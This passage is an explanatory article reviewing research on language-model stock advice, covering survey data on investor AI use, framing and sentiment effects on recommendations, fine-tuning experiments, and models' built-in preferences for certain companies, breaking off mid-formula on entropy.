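# Stock advice from language models: bias, sentiment and reliability

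## How does a language model come to recommend a stock?

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini use language models to write their answers. Many people now ask these chatbots which stocks to buy, and the answers often include company names, reasons and a suggested percentage for each holding. Researchers in finance and computer science have begun to test these answers. For example, they reword a news story to see whether the advice changes, or they simulate buying the recommended stocks and track their performance.

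Some companies already offer more than advice. In September 2026 the US broker Robinhood launched trading agents, programs that act on a customer's behalf. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that customers can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How many investors use AI

Estimates of how many investors use AI vary widely, mostly because pollsters ask different people different questions. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) cites four recent surveys in which 54% to 70% of investors had used AI to get investment information or support a financial decision. In one of these, Investing.com's survey of 938 US investors, 62% said they use AI to research stocks or other assets, but only 22% use it to help with portfolio decisions, according to the press release that Hedge Fund Alpha carried.

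An earlier survey found a lower figure. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) reports that 47% of 2,175 US retail investors (individuals investing their own money) used generative AI for financial information or investment decisions. Of those users, 41% did so rarely. About half of the sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and the rest from the brokerage app Public, so the respondents may be more comfortable with technology than most investors.

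Other results fall well outside Baldinger's range. SoFi, which sells investment services, surveyed 1,000 US adults for its *AI investing survey 2026* (2026) and reported that three in four investors turn to AI with investing questions. In June 2026 YouGov polled a nationally representative US sample. Among the 854 investors in it who had no current financial adviser, only 14% said they used AI to learn about investment products or strategies. The share was 25% among Generation Z and 4% among Baby Boomers.

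Younger investors use AI more in Britain too. Research by the asset manager Fidelity International found that 23% of UK retail investors use generative AI to support investment decisions, including 36% of those aged 18 to 34 and 5% of the over-55s (International Adviser, *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions*). In July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some, and four in five had used AI for help with investing (*Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*). The widest survey, EY's *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026), covered more than 18,000 consumers in 23 countries, whether or not they invested. About 49% had used AI for savings or investment decisions in the previous six months.

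Around half of investors, perhaps more, have probably asked AI something about investing. The share who use it as a regular source is probably much smaller, since the high figures mostly count people who have tried a chatbot once.

### What goes into an answer

A model writes its answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next piece. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This procedure doesn't require the model to estimate what the company is worth, although the model can write out an estimate along the way, and current models often produce pages of intermediate reasoning before they reply.

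The probabilities depend first on training. Developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts its training text well, then adjust them further towards answers that people, or other models, rate highly. The result is closer to a set of tendencies than to a store of documents. A company that features in thousands of enthusiastic articles influences those tendencies more than one that hardly anyone writes about. Investment habits can influence them too. In tests that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, models often named index funds from Vanguard or Fidelity when users had not asked for specific products. Gupta (2026), in *Your Portfolio on AI*, suggests Reddit as a plausible source of this leaning, since the site has a large community of Vanguard enthusiasts.

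Training also stops on a certain date, so without newer text, the model's information about a company's price and profits is as old as that date. Researchers who test models on past years face the opposite problem, look-ahead bias, because the model may already have learned in training what happened next.

Newer information has to come in through the prompt, the text the user supplies, and the prompt's wording matters a great deal. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), who work at Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, compared several prompts in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*. Every month from April 2025 to January 2026, they had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 stocks in Spain's main index, the IBEX 35, between 0 and 1. The simplest prompt told the chatbot to act as a financial manager and left the criteria open, so the user could not know what the score was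 supposed to measure. A second prompt set the criteria: valuation and growth counted for 20% each, and financial health, price trends, the state of the industry and sentiment counted for 15% each.

A prompt can also contain the answer the user hopes for. *The double-edged mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) found that users can get a chatbot to confirm what they want to believe even when the chatbot has no bias.

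With web search switched on, the chatbot's software looks up pages and adds their text to the prompt. This provides more current information but can also introduce new errors. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk saw a chatbot use the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG instead of those of Amadeus IT Group, a different company. Another answer combined 2025 earnings per share with a 2024 share price. Such errors became less frequent with newer versions but still occurred in January 2026.

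Users rarely see the system prompt, the instructions that a company gives the model before the user's question, but it can have a large effect on what the model recommends. Gupta describes a wealth-management platform whose assistant ran on ChatGPT and Gemini. In December 2025 the platform rewrote its system prompt to encourage recommendations of specific stocks and funds, and the share of answers with an explicit recommendation to buy rose from 18% to 33%. The platform reversed the change in January 2026, and the share fell to 6%.

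The recommendation also depends on chance. Suppose that after the words "My rating is" a model gives "buy" a probability of 60%, "hold" 30% and "sell" 10%. If the program picks at random using these probabilities, ten people who ask the same question will get about six buys, three holds and one sell. Developers can make the most likely word even more likely by lowering a setting called temperature. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which here gives 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely word. Search can vary too. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk saw a chatbot consult dozens of sources for one query and only two for a comparable one.

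### Scoring a headline, rating a company, building a portfolio

Studies of AI stock advice cover at least three tasks, and a good result in one says little about the others.

The simplest method is to score headlines. A researcher shows the model a headline, asks whether it is good or bad for the company, turns the replies into numbers such as +1 and −1, and compares them with what the share price did next. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk cite 2023 work by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which scores from ChatGPT could predict returns better than those from traditional data providers. This is largely a test of reading, because the model does not have to judge whether the stock is cheap or expensive.

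Rating one company requires that judgement. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave models 8,868 long analyst reports, each about a single firm, and asked for a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. Good prospects are not enough for a bullish rating, because the share price may already reflect them.

Building a portfolio is harder still, because the model has to choose several investments and decide how much to put in each, and the result should suit a particular person. It should also be diversified, with the money spread so widely that trouble at one company does little damage. If 25 stocks each have company-specific swings of 40% a year, and those swings are independent, splitting the money equally among them reduces the swings to 40% divided by the square root of 25, or 8%. Swings of the whole market remain. An index fund holds all or nearly all the stocks in an index such as the S&P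 500, which is about as diversified as a portfolio can be within one market. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily recommendations from several models and found the resulting portfolios undiversified.

Some studies combine two tasks, scoring companies and building a portfolio. In the Spanish test, the chatbots only scored the companies. The researchers then built the portfolio by buying the five stocks with the highest scores and betting against the five with the lowest. Someone who asks a chatbot for "five good stocks" does not get that procedure, including its bets against low-scoring stocks, and should not expect the same returns.

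### Five tests of reliability

"Is the advice any good?" breaks down into five questions, and researchers need a different experiment for each.

| Test | What the advice must do | How researchers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from bias | Stay the same when only something irrelevant changes | Change one detail, such as the tone of a story, and compare the answers |
| Consistency | Stay the same when nothing changes | Repeat the same question many times |
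| Calibration | Carry a confidence that matches its record | Check whether forecasts made with 70% confidence come true 70% of the time |
| Suitability | Fit the client's goals, circumstances and willingness to take risk | Vary the client and see whether the portfolio follows |
| Return above a benchmark | Earn more than a fair comparison would have earned | Track the recommended stocks against an index or a similar portfolio |

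The last of these needs the most care, because a risky portfolio will beat the market in most good years without any skill in choosing stocks. Analysts correct for this with beta, which measures how strongly a portfolio tends to move with the market. A portfolio with a beta of 1 tends to move one for one with the market. At a beta of 1.5, a 10% market gain should go with a 15% portfolio gain, and a 10% fall with a 15% loss. The abnormal return, or alpha, is the return left after subtracting what the portfolio's risks should have earned.

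Suppose the market gains 10% in a year and a chatbot's portfolio with a beta of 1.5 gains 14%. The risk-free rate, the return on a safe asset such as short-term government debt, is zero that year.

Expected return = risk-free rate + beta × (market return − risk-free rate) = 0% + 1.5 × (10% − 0%) = 15%

Alpha = actual return − expected return = 14% − 15% = −1%

The portfolio beat the market by four percentage points, but it earned less than an investor could have made from an index fund with the same exposure to the market. An investor with $100 could have borrowed another $50 at zero interest, put all $150 into the fund and made $15, compared with the portfolio's $14.

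Something similar seems to happen with real recommendations. The research library Altiorem notes in its summary of *AI managed household portfolios* that the returns may exceed market benchmarks, but that no abnormal return remains after adjusting for risk. Carlin and colleagues compared each stock with others of similar size, valuation and recent performance, so a portfolio of large, fast-rising companies doesn't show an abnormal return just because all such companies did well that year. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk instead report "alpha" as the difference between a portfolio's return and the index's, with no correction for beta, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

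Advice can pass one of the five tests and fail another. If a chatbot tells a retired person to put all their savings into one chip stock and the stock doubles, the return is excellent but the advice was still unsuitable. In the Spanish test, a chatbot gave every bank the same default score of 0.85, which was consistent but useless for choosing between them.

A model can also be well calibrated without being profitable. With the simplest prompt, the four chatbots correctly predicted whether a stock would beat the index about 55% of the time. If they had stated 55% confidence in every forecast, they would have been nearly perfectly calibrated. Yet the portfolios built from their scores beat the index by an average of only 0.35% a month, which Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk could not distinguish from zero.

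In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues tested 32 models with 64 investor profiles. The models generally produced portfolios suited to the investor's characteristics, but some of the results pointed to home bias, an excessive preference for shares from the investor's own country. On past data, the portfolios did about as well as professionally managed ones.

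### When sentiment is evidence and when it is a bias

Bias is hard to test for because much of what could sway a model should sway it. The main example is sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text sounds apart from the facts it reports. Journalists write gloomily about a company that has lost its largest customer, and it is reasonable for a model to lower its rating after reading the story. The structured prompt in the Spanish test even required the model to consider tone, with news sentiment making up 12% of the total score (80% of a category worth 15%).

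Whether optimism about a stock predicts higher returns depends on what the optimism is about. *Wisdom or Whims?* (2025) used language models to classify the trading strategies in 96 million social media posts. Optimism about fundamentals, such as a company's profits, tended to precede higher returns, while optimism about price patterns tended to precede lower ones, particularly when it came from short-term or inexperienced users. A model that raised its rating of a stock for both kinds of optimism would therefore be wrong to do so when the optimism was about price patterns.

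Sentiment becomes a bias when a difference in tone changes the model's advice even though the facts are the same. Suppose a company's sales grew by 4% when analysts had expected 5%. One report might say that sales "climbed a solid 4%, just shy of the 5% forecast", and another that they "limped to 4%, missing the 5% forecast". Both reports contain the same two numbers, so a model that recommended buying after the first and selling after the second would be responding to the wording.

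Real news stories rarely come in such pairs. A reporter who writes "limped" may have spoken to worried suppliers and left them out of the article, in which case the gloomy word conveys real information. A correlation between the tone of published news and a model's ratings therefore cannot establish bias. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to write both versions themselves and keep the facts the same.

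## Does the tone of the news change the recommendation?

In experiments, the tone of the news often changes the recommendation, although the size of the effect differs greatly between models. *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), from CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers and analysts, reports the test closest to professional investing. The researchers sent 900 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models. The prompts covered ten scenarios, such as credit defaults, stress tests and portfolio performance, and presented the same financial data either positively or negatively.

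The models' evaluations changed depending on how the information was presented. The effect was strongest and most consistent for client retention and for drawdown, the fall in an investment's value from its peak. Both are easy to describe by either what was kept or what was lost. For example, a manager who kept 90% of clients lost 10%, and a fund that fell by a fifth kept four-fifths of its value.

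Adding a definition of framing bias to the prompt did little to reduce the effect. Rewriting the prompt by hand to include both the positive and the negative view worked best. A separate language model that looked for one-sided prompts and restructured them also helped in most tests, but it did no better than people.

### The same odds in two wordings

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, measured how often wording changes the advice. They assembled 240 high-stakes decisions, a quarter about finance and the rest about health, careers and legal matters, and described the chance of success either as a gain or as a loss. In one, a user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version a 40% chance that the outcome will not be positive.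 Seven models answered each version separately with "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The researchers repeated this for success rates of 20%, 40% and 80%.

The answer differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases overall. The rate for each model covers all four subject areas:

| Model | Share of answers that changed with the wording |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
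| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63% of cases. In 92% of the changes, the loss version turned an "uncertain" into a "no", or a "yes" into an "uncertain", so the loss wording mostly made the advice more cautious. Random variation explains only a small part of the changes. When three of the models answered the same wording repeatedly, any two answers differed about 7% of the time, compared with 34% when the wordings differed.

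Some of the changes are defensible. A user who mentions a 40% chance of failure may be worried about it, and a good adviser would take that into account. The startup question also leaves out how much the user could gain or lose, so it has no single correct answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their scenarios don't give enough information to determine the right advice.

They also tried two remedies on those three models. Telling a model to identify both probabilities before answering reduced the share of changed answers from 34% to 23%. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced it to about 7%, but a large drop was almost guaranteed there because the gain and loss versions then contain the same sentence.

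Giving a model more facts may not do much to reduce the effect of wording on its choices. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between a safe option and a gamble, with the safe option worded as either lives saved or lives lost. Before choosing, they could open cards with further details. Across 18 combinations of model and card limit, the gap in choices between the two wordings fell to within 10 percentage points in only two. Ten still showed an effect, and six were inconclusive.

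None of those six models reasoned before answering. The same paper cites 2026 work by Ge and colleagues, who found reasoning models largely insensitive to gain-loss wording. GPT-5's rate of 33% is hard to reconcile with that finding, because GPT-5 also reasons before it answers. The tasks may explain the difference. Ge and colleagues studied risky choices, in which a model can often calculate which option pays more, while the startup question provides very little to calculate with.

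Rewording can change a model's answer even when the question has a correct one. *FramingQA* (2026) tested openly available models on questions in law, medicine and finance. A model could have moderate average accuracy but almost no consistency, because it answered the same question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another.

In any experiment on wording, it is hard to change the tone of a sentence and be sure that nothing else has changed. *Framing Matters* (2026) argues that existing work on language models tends to mix up framing with persuasion or with differences in fact. Researchers can avoid this by using a cue that contains no information about the investment.

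### A cheerful picture before a risky choice

Zheng (2026) used pictures as the cue in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 (March 2026), played an investment game that economists had earlier used with people. In each round, the model chooses between a bond, which always pays $3, and a stock, which either pays $10 or loses $10. The stock is either good, with a 75% chance of paying $10, or bad, with a 25% chance. The computer picks the type at random before the game and keeps it for all six rounds.

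Before each choice, the model looks at a picture and describes the events or memories that the picture brings to mind. Zheng collected 691 pictures from Google Images, including marriage proposals, defeated sports teams and plain desks, and ten volunteers rated each from −2 (most negative) to +2 (most positive). The model is told that the pictures have no connection to the investment. After the choice, it sees how the stock did and estimates the probability that the stock is the good type. Each of the eight models played 100 games, for a total of 4,800 choices.

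The game has the advantage that the best choice is known. Let q be the probability that the stock is good. Then:

Chance of a $10 gain = 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q

Expected payoff = 10 × (0.25 + 0.5q) − 10 × (0.75 − 0.5q) = 10q − 5 dollars

The bond pays $3, so the stock has the higher average payoff when 10q − 5 is greater than 3, or when q is above 0.8. A risk-neutral investor, who cares only about the average payoff, would then choose the stock. An investor who dislikes risk would want a higher q.

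The probability q that the stock is good depends on the results so far. A gain is three times as likely from a good stock as from a bad one, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, each gain triples the odds that the stock is good and each loss divides them by three. The odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 3 to 1 after one gain (q = 0.75) and 9 to 1 after two (q = 0.9).

| Results so far | q | Expected payoff of the stock | Better choice |
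|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | $0.00 | Bond |
| One gain | 0.75 | $2.50 | Bond |
| One gain, one loss | 0.50 | $0.00 | Bond |
| Two gains | 0.90 | $4.00 | Stock |
| Two gains, one loss | 0.75 | $2.50 | Bond |

A risk-neutral player should therefore buy the stock only when gains outnumber losses by at least two. The player has no reason to buy it earlier just to learn about it, because players see the stock's result even when they choose the bond. A player who follows this rule buys the stock in about 21% of rounds on average, while the models bought it in 46%.

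The models chose the stock less than 40% of the time after the most negative pictures and about 52% of the time after the most positive ones, a difference of a little over 12 percentage points. Zheng puts the effect at 16.8 points, based on a regression that divides the pictures into ten equal groups by rating. Stock choice rises by 1.68 points with each step up to a more positive group. Multiplying by ten gives 16.8, but there are only nine steps between the lowest and highest groups, so about 15 points would be a fairer estimate of the full range.

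The stated probabilities averaged 0.49, against a correct average of 0.50. Each step toward a more positive picture raised them by only 0.03 percentage points, which Zheng could not distinguish from zero. But at the same stated probability, a model was more likely to buy the stock after a positive picture than after a negative one.

These mistakes cost money within the game. A model that buys the stock when q is 0.5 gives up $3 on average, and one that buys at 0.75 gives up 50 cents. The models would have earned significantly more if they had followed their own stated probabilities. The pictures had a similar effect on two small models from other companies, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, although Zheng ran only 50 games with each.

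### Why the choice moved more than the probability

Zheng attributes the effect to the text a model writes about the picture before choosing. If the model has just written about a championship celebration, that text is still in the conversation when it chooses between the stock and the bond. Each new word depends on all the text so far, so cheerful text can make "stock" a more likely answer even though it has no bearing on the payoffs.

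Zheng tested this by comparing different responses to the same picture. Because the output is partly random, the model may describe a photograph cheerfully in one game and more sombrely in another. Zheng scored the sentiment of each description with standard software. For the same picture, a description one point more positive was associated with a 4-percentage-point rise in the probability of choosing the stock. When the analysis controlled for the description's sentiment, the picture's own rating no longer had a significant effect.

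This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Zheng did not assign the descriptions at random, so something earlier in the conversation could have influenced both the description and the choice. The link was also clear only for positive pictures, and was weaker for negative ones, where it could have been due to chance.

The order of the questions also matters. In the main experiment, the model gives its probability at the end of the round, after its choice and the result. By then the picture is further back in the conversation and there is new evidence about the stock. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the picture, more positive pictures did raise it, by about 0.4 points per step or nearly 4 points over the full range. That is much smaller than the effect on choices, but it shows that irrelevant context can also shift the stated probabilities.

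Zheng also checked whether the word "stock" was responsible, since a model might favour stocks because so much of its training text recommends them. The pattern remained when Zheng renamed the options "Asset 1" and "Asset 2", and when Zheng told the model to base its choice only on the stated probability.

In another version, Zheng removed the pictures, and the models still bought the stock far more often than their probabilities justified. The pictures therefore can't explain most of the gap between belief and choice, though they somewhat increased or reduced the models' excessive risk-taking. A negative picture could improve a model's results by steering it towards the bond, which was usually the better choice.

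The pictures had more influence when the model's stated confidence was low. In the quarter of rounds where it was lowest, each step towards a more positive picture raised stock choice by about 3 points, compared with 1.1 points in the other rounds.

### Training a model on good or bad news

If text in the conversation can influence a choice, text in the training data might too. Zheng tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini (training it further) on fictional examples, which it could not have seen before. Zheng trained two versions on financial news, one on 5,287 positive items and the other on 4,713 negative ones, and two more on restaurant reviews, one on about 4,000 positive reviews and the other on about 4,000 negative ones.

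The four versions then played the same investment game:

| Training text | Stock choice after positive text | Stock choice after negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 59% | 34% |
| Restaurant reviews | 51% | 42% |

The difference for financial news is 25 points. This may not be surprising, since a model trained only on good news about companies could infer that companies tend to do well. The effect of restaurant reviews is harder to explain this way. Positive reviews raised stock choice by 9 points, even though a good meal has no bearing on the chance that a stock pays $10.

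The shift extended to other decisions about risk. When asked to divide money between an S&P 500 index fund and safe government debt, the version trained on positive financial news put 13% more into the fund than the version trained on negative news. The difference rose to 55% when the sum was a hundred times larger.

The part of Zheng's work closest to the tone of news used a news item or a restaurant review as the cue before each choice, because OpenAI did not allow picture inputs for fine-tuned models. The model was again instructed not to base its decision on the cue. A positive text still raised the share of choices that went to the stock by about 20 points in the versions trained on negative text and by about 41 points in those trained on positive text. These effects are larger than those of the pictures, but they come from a single small model from 2024 with unusual training. The news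 items were also unrelated to the stock on offer, whereas investors usually show a chatbot news about the company they are asking about.

### From headlines to returns

Zheng next gave the four fine-tuned versions a more realistic task, based on Lopez-Lira and Tang's work on headlines. Each version scored 2024 headlines about S&P 500 companies as good (+1), bad (−1) or uncertain (0).

The version trained on positive financial news gave companies an average score of 0.20, and the one trained on negative news gave −0.41. Data provider RavenPack's commercial sentiment score averaged 0.01 on the same news. The versions trained on restaurant reviews also differed, with averages of −0.08 and −0.33. Every version scored the same headlines, so the differences between the versions came entirely from the extra training.

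Two examples show how this happens. For the headline "Nordson Corp Updates Annual Guidance", the version trained on positive financial news gave +1 because the update suggested revenue growth, while the version trained on negative news gave −1 because the update had no clear figures. It is unclear from the headline whether Nordson raised or cut its forecast. The second headline reported that a rating agency had confirmed Warner Bros. Discovery's credit rating at BBB− with a stable outlook. Zheng reports that one restaurant-trained version treated this as a sign of solid finances and the other as a sign of weakness. Both readings are reasonable, since BBB− is the lowest investment-grade rating.

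The versions disagreed more often on long or complicated headlines and on stories less relevant to the company. Those trained on financial news disagreed less often when the headline contained more digits. Tone and background seem to matter most when the facts are open to interpretation.

To see whether the differences affected returns, Zheng simulated a portfolio for each version. Each morning it bought the fifth of stocks whose overnight news scored best and bet against the fifth whose news scored worst, then closed all positions at the end of the day. The portfolios performed similarly until June 2024. After that, those based on the positively trained versions fell behind, especially the one trained on financial news. Zheng suggests that prices had often already risen on the good news and then fell back, so portfolios based on overly positive scores bought too late.

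The result is suggestive, but an investor could not rely on it. The simulation leaves out trading costs, which would be high for a portfolio that changes every day. It also covers only one year, and the gap appears mainly in the second half. Zheng reports stronger results when the test begins in 2021, but GPT-4o-mini's training data covers some of those earlier years, so look-ahead bias could partly explain them.

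Such a shift does not require fine-tuning. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), a model that had to classify news alerts as positive or negative for a company's stock labelled 67.6% of them positive. When the researchers told it to be less optimistic, it labelled 0.2% or less of the same alerts positive. Adjusting the model's optimism directly, by changing its internal calculations rather than the prompt, gave them much finer control. With less optimism, the alerts that the model still called positive had slightly higher average returns, 1.05% instead of 0.95%.

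In this test, a request similar to "be realistic, don't be too optimistic" made the classifications useless, because the model labeled almost everything negative and could no longer separate good news from bad. A user who writes such a request might expect just a slightly more careful answer.

### How much of this applies to ordinary stock questions?

Few people show a chatbot an unrelated photograph, such as one of a crying basketball player, before asking about their savings. Zheng argues that real conversations are still full of other irrelevant material, such as screenshots, earlier complaints and preferences saved from previous chats. The results with news items and restaurant reviews support this, because they show that ordinary text can have the same kind of effect as a picture.

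The format of the answer may be a bigger limitation. Zheng's prompt let the model answer only "stock" or "bond". A chatbot can usually set out its reasons before it answers, and in this game a few lines of arithmetic would be enough to find the right choice. Longer answers might therefore reduce the effect of an irrelevant picture, but they might also give the model more room to justify a choice that the tone had already made more likely.

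In the game, irrelevant pictures influenced newer models much less. Each step towards a more positive picture raised stock choice by 2.4 points among the five older models, but by only about 0.3 points among the three GPT-5.4 models. Over the full range of pictures, this adds up to more than 20 points for the older models and about 3 for the newer ones. The main result of 16.8 points is an average over both groups and mostly reflects models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the effect is likely to be considerably smaller in more recent models.

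The same may not be true of wording. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 changed its answer slightly more often than the older GPT-4.1-mini. A model may be able to disregard a picture that the instructions describe as unrelated and still respond to how a user describes the investment, because the wording is part of the question and the model isn't instructed to ignore it.

A model also should not ignore the tone of news completely. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) summarises nearly two decades of research in which pessimistic coverage and the frequency of negative words helped predict returns and company earnings. Much of that research used simple word counts, so the predictive value does not depend on a sophisticated reading of the article.

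*Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) found that the narrative in earnings calls, where executives discuss their company's results with analysts, helped to predict later changes in earnings. Human analysts used this information imperfectly, reacting too strongly to optimistic language and far too weakly to language about uncertainty.

A model is therefore biased when it reacts more or less than the tone warrants. Zheng's pictures are a clear test because the correct reaction to them is zero. For a real article about a real company, the correct reaction is above zero but unknown, and it probably varies with the publication and the type of news.

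Web search could make an overreaction worse. News agencies sell the same story to many outlets, and *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* points out that methods that score each article separately can give such a story too much weight. A chatbot that finds one gloomy report on eight websites might treat it as eight pieces of evidence. None of the experiments on pictures or wording used chatbots with web search.

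They also did not test the most common situation, in which someone pastes in an article about a company and asks whether to buy the stock. The study of earnings calls suggests a way to test this. Its author altered the language of call transcripts and fed them to two sets of statistical models, one trained to predict analysts' forecasts and the other to predict actual earnings. Comparing the two shows how far analysts' reactions to a type of language differ from what that language predicts about earnings. Researchers could similarly give a chatbot an upbeat and a gloomy version of the same earnings report, then compare the difference in its recommendations with the difference in how stocks have usually performed after upbeat and gloomy reports.

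## Which companies do models favour before reading the evidence?

Language models learn to associate company names with other things during training. These associations can produce a built-in preference for buying or selling a company's stock, which shows when the evidence in the prompt is balanced. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) found such preferences in all six models they tested. Most of the models leaned towards buying, especially for technology companies and the largest companies.

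### Equal arguments for and against

Lee and colleagues chose 427 companies that had stayed in the S&P 500 for the previous five years, so that the models would probably have plenty of information about them. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made up the evidence, writing four reasons to buy and four to sell for each company. Half described events and half used financial figures, and each included a prediction that the share price would rise or fall by 5%.

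In one example, the prompt gives two reasons to buy Diamondback Energy, an oil producer: a joint venture that will lower the cost of handling water, and a lower price-to-earnings ratio than similar companies. It also gives two reasons to sell: disappointing wells on newly acquired land, and little protection against a fall in oil prices. Each reason comes with a 5% rise or fall, so the four cancel out. The model's answer was still to buy, with the explanation that the gains outweighed the losses.

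The models had to answer "buy" or "sell", with no option to hold. Each model made the decision ten times per company, with the arguments in random order, and the researchers ran the whole procedure three times. They then calculated a preference score:

Preference score = (buys − sells) / (buys + sells)

Eight buys and two sells give (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. A model that always buys scores 1, one that always sells scores −1, and one that does each equally often scores 0. These are the average scores for three of the eleven sectors:

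| Model | Technology | Financial services | Consumer staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Small | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.13 | −0.14 | −0.23 |

A score of 0.92 means the model bought in 96% of trials, and −0.14 means it bought in 43%. Technology had the highest score in every model except Llama 4 Scout, which scored energy slightly higher.

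Share prices have risen more often than they have fallen over the long run, so a general leaning towards buying is partly defensible when a model has no "hold" option. The long-run rise in prices doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 bought technology companies in 96% of trials and financial companies in only 82%.

The invented arguments might explain some of that difference. All six models read the same ones, so if Gemini 2.5 Pro happened to write more convincing reasons to buy technology companies than banks, every model could lean towards technology for that reason. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully capture the biases of the model that wrote the evidence. Attaching the same arguments to different company names would be a stronger test. The evidence for differences between models is stronger, because DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 read identical arguments and reached very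 different decisions.

### Do models prefer large companies?

An earlier version of the paper did not show which companies the models favoured, because it reported the absolute value of the score. This measures how strongly a model leaned, but not whether it leaned towards buying or selling. Eight buys and two sells gave 0.6, and so did two buys and eight sells. In that version, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest companies and 0.67 for the smallest, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.43 and 0.40. The higher scores for large companies might mean that the models gave more buy answers for them, or only that the answers leaned more strongly one way, whether to buy or to sell.

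The latest version shows whether scores are positive or negative, and its results support the first interpretation. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 0.87 for the largest quarter of the companies to 0.66 for the smallest quarter. GPT-4.1's fell from 0.09 to −0.16, so it leaned slightly towards buying the largest companies and slightly towards selling the smallest. The other four models also generally had lower scores for smaller companies.

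Comparing the two versions also shows that a model can be neutral on average but still favour some companies over others. GPT-4.1's average signed scores were close to zero, but its average absolute scores were around 0.4, because it leaned towards buying some companies and selling others, and these leanings mostly cancelled out. Chance explains only part of the 0.4, since ten tosses of a fair coin give an average absolute score of about 0.25.

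Even the smallest companies in the sample belong to the S&P 500, so the result covers only large and very large companies, not ones that few people have heard of.

### A leaning against momentum

Momentum investors buy stocks that have recently risen, expecting them to keep rising, while contrarians buy stocks that have fallen, expecting them to recover. To see which view the models favoured, Lee and colleagues gave them one argument of each kind about the same company, both with an expected price change of 5%. In half of the cases, the momentum argument was for buying and the contrarian argument was for selling. The positions were swapped in the other half, so a general preference for buying would help both views equally.

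All six models sided more often with the contrarian argument than with the argument that a rising price will keep rising. The difference was largest for Qwen3-235B, which chose the contrarian argument about 84% of the time, and almost zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was statistically significant in every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small. This is perhaps surprising, because the models also favour large technology companies, many of which had risen a great deal in price.

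### What happens when the evidence points the other way

A built-in preference would matter less if it affected advice only when the evidence was evenly balanced. Lee and colleagues therefore tested whether the preference persisted when most of the evidence opposed it. For each model, they took the group of companies it favoured most and supplied more arguments against the preference than for it. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of trials in which the model reversed its first leaning.

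If a prompt gives two reasons to buy and three to sell, each worth 5%, the stated price changes add up to −5%, so a model that weighed them equally would always sell. When the prompt contained only arguments against a model's preference, every model reversed its preference close to 100% of the time. That rate dropped sharply when the prompt included even one argument for the preferred side. In one trial, the prompt gave one reason to buy the oil services company Halliburton and two reasons to sell it, each worth 5%, and the model's answer was to buy. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout, which had the strongest preferences, reversed least often when the two sides were close in number. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed more often.

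Stronger opposing arguments did not fully overcome the models' preferences either. In one version of the momentum test, the researchers kept the predicted change at 5% in the argument for the preferred view and raised it to 6%, 8%, 10% and 15% in the opposing argument. Reversals gradually became more frequent, but even at 15% most models reversed in fewer than 60% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the weakest preference between the two views, reversed substantially more often than the others.

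Lee and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that the models give more weight to evidence that agrees with their existing views. A model might instead weigh both sides correctly but have a fixed tendency to answer "buy" that a small majority of opposing arguments can't overcome. The flip rates are consistent with both explanations, and the result for the user is the same.

The models' uncertainty followed a similar pattern. Entropy measures how evenly a model divides the probability between "buy" and "sell":

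Entropy = −P(buy) × log₂ P(buy) − P(sell) × log₂ P(sell)

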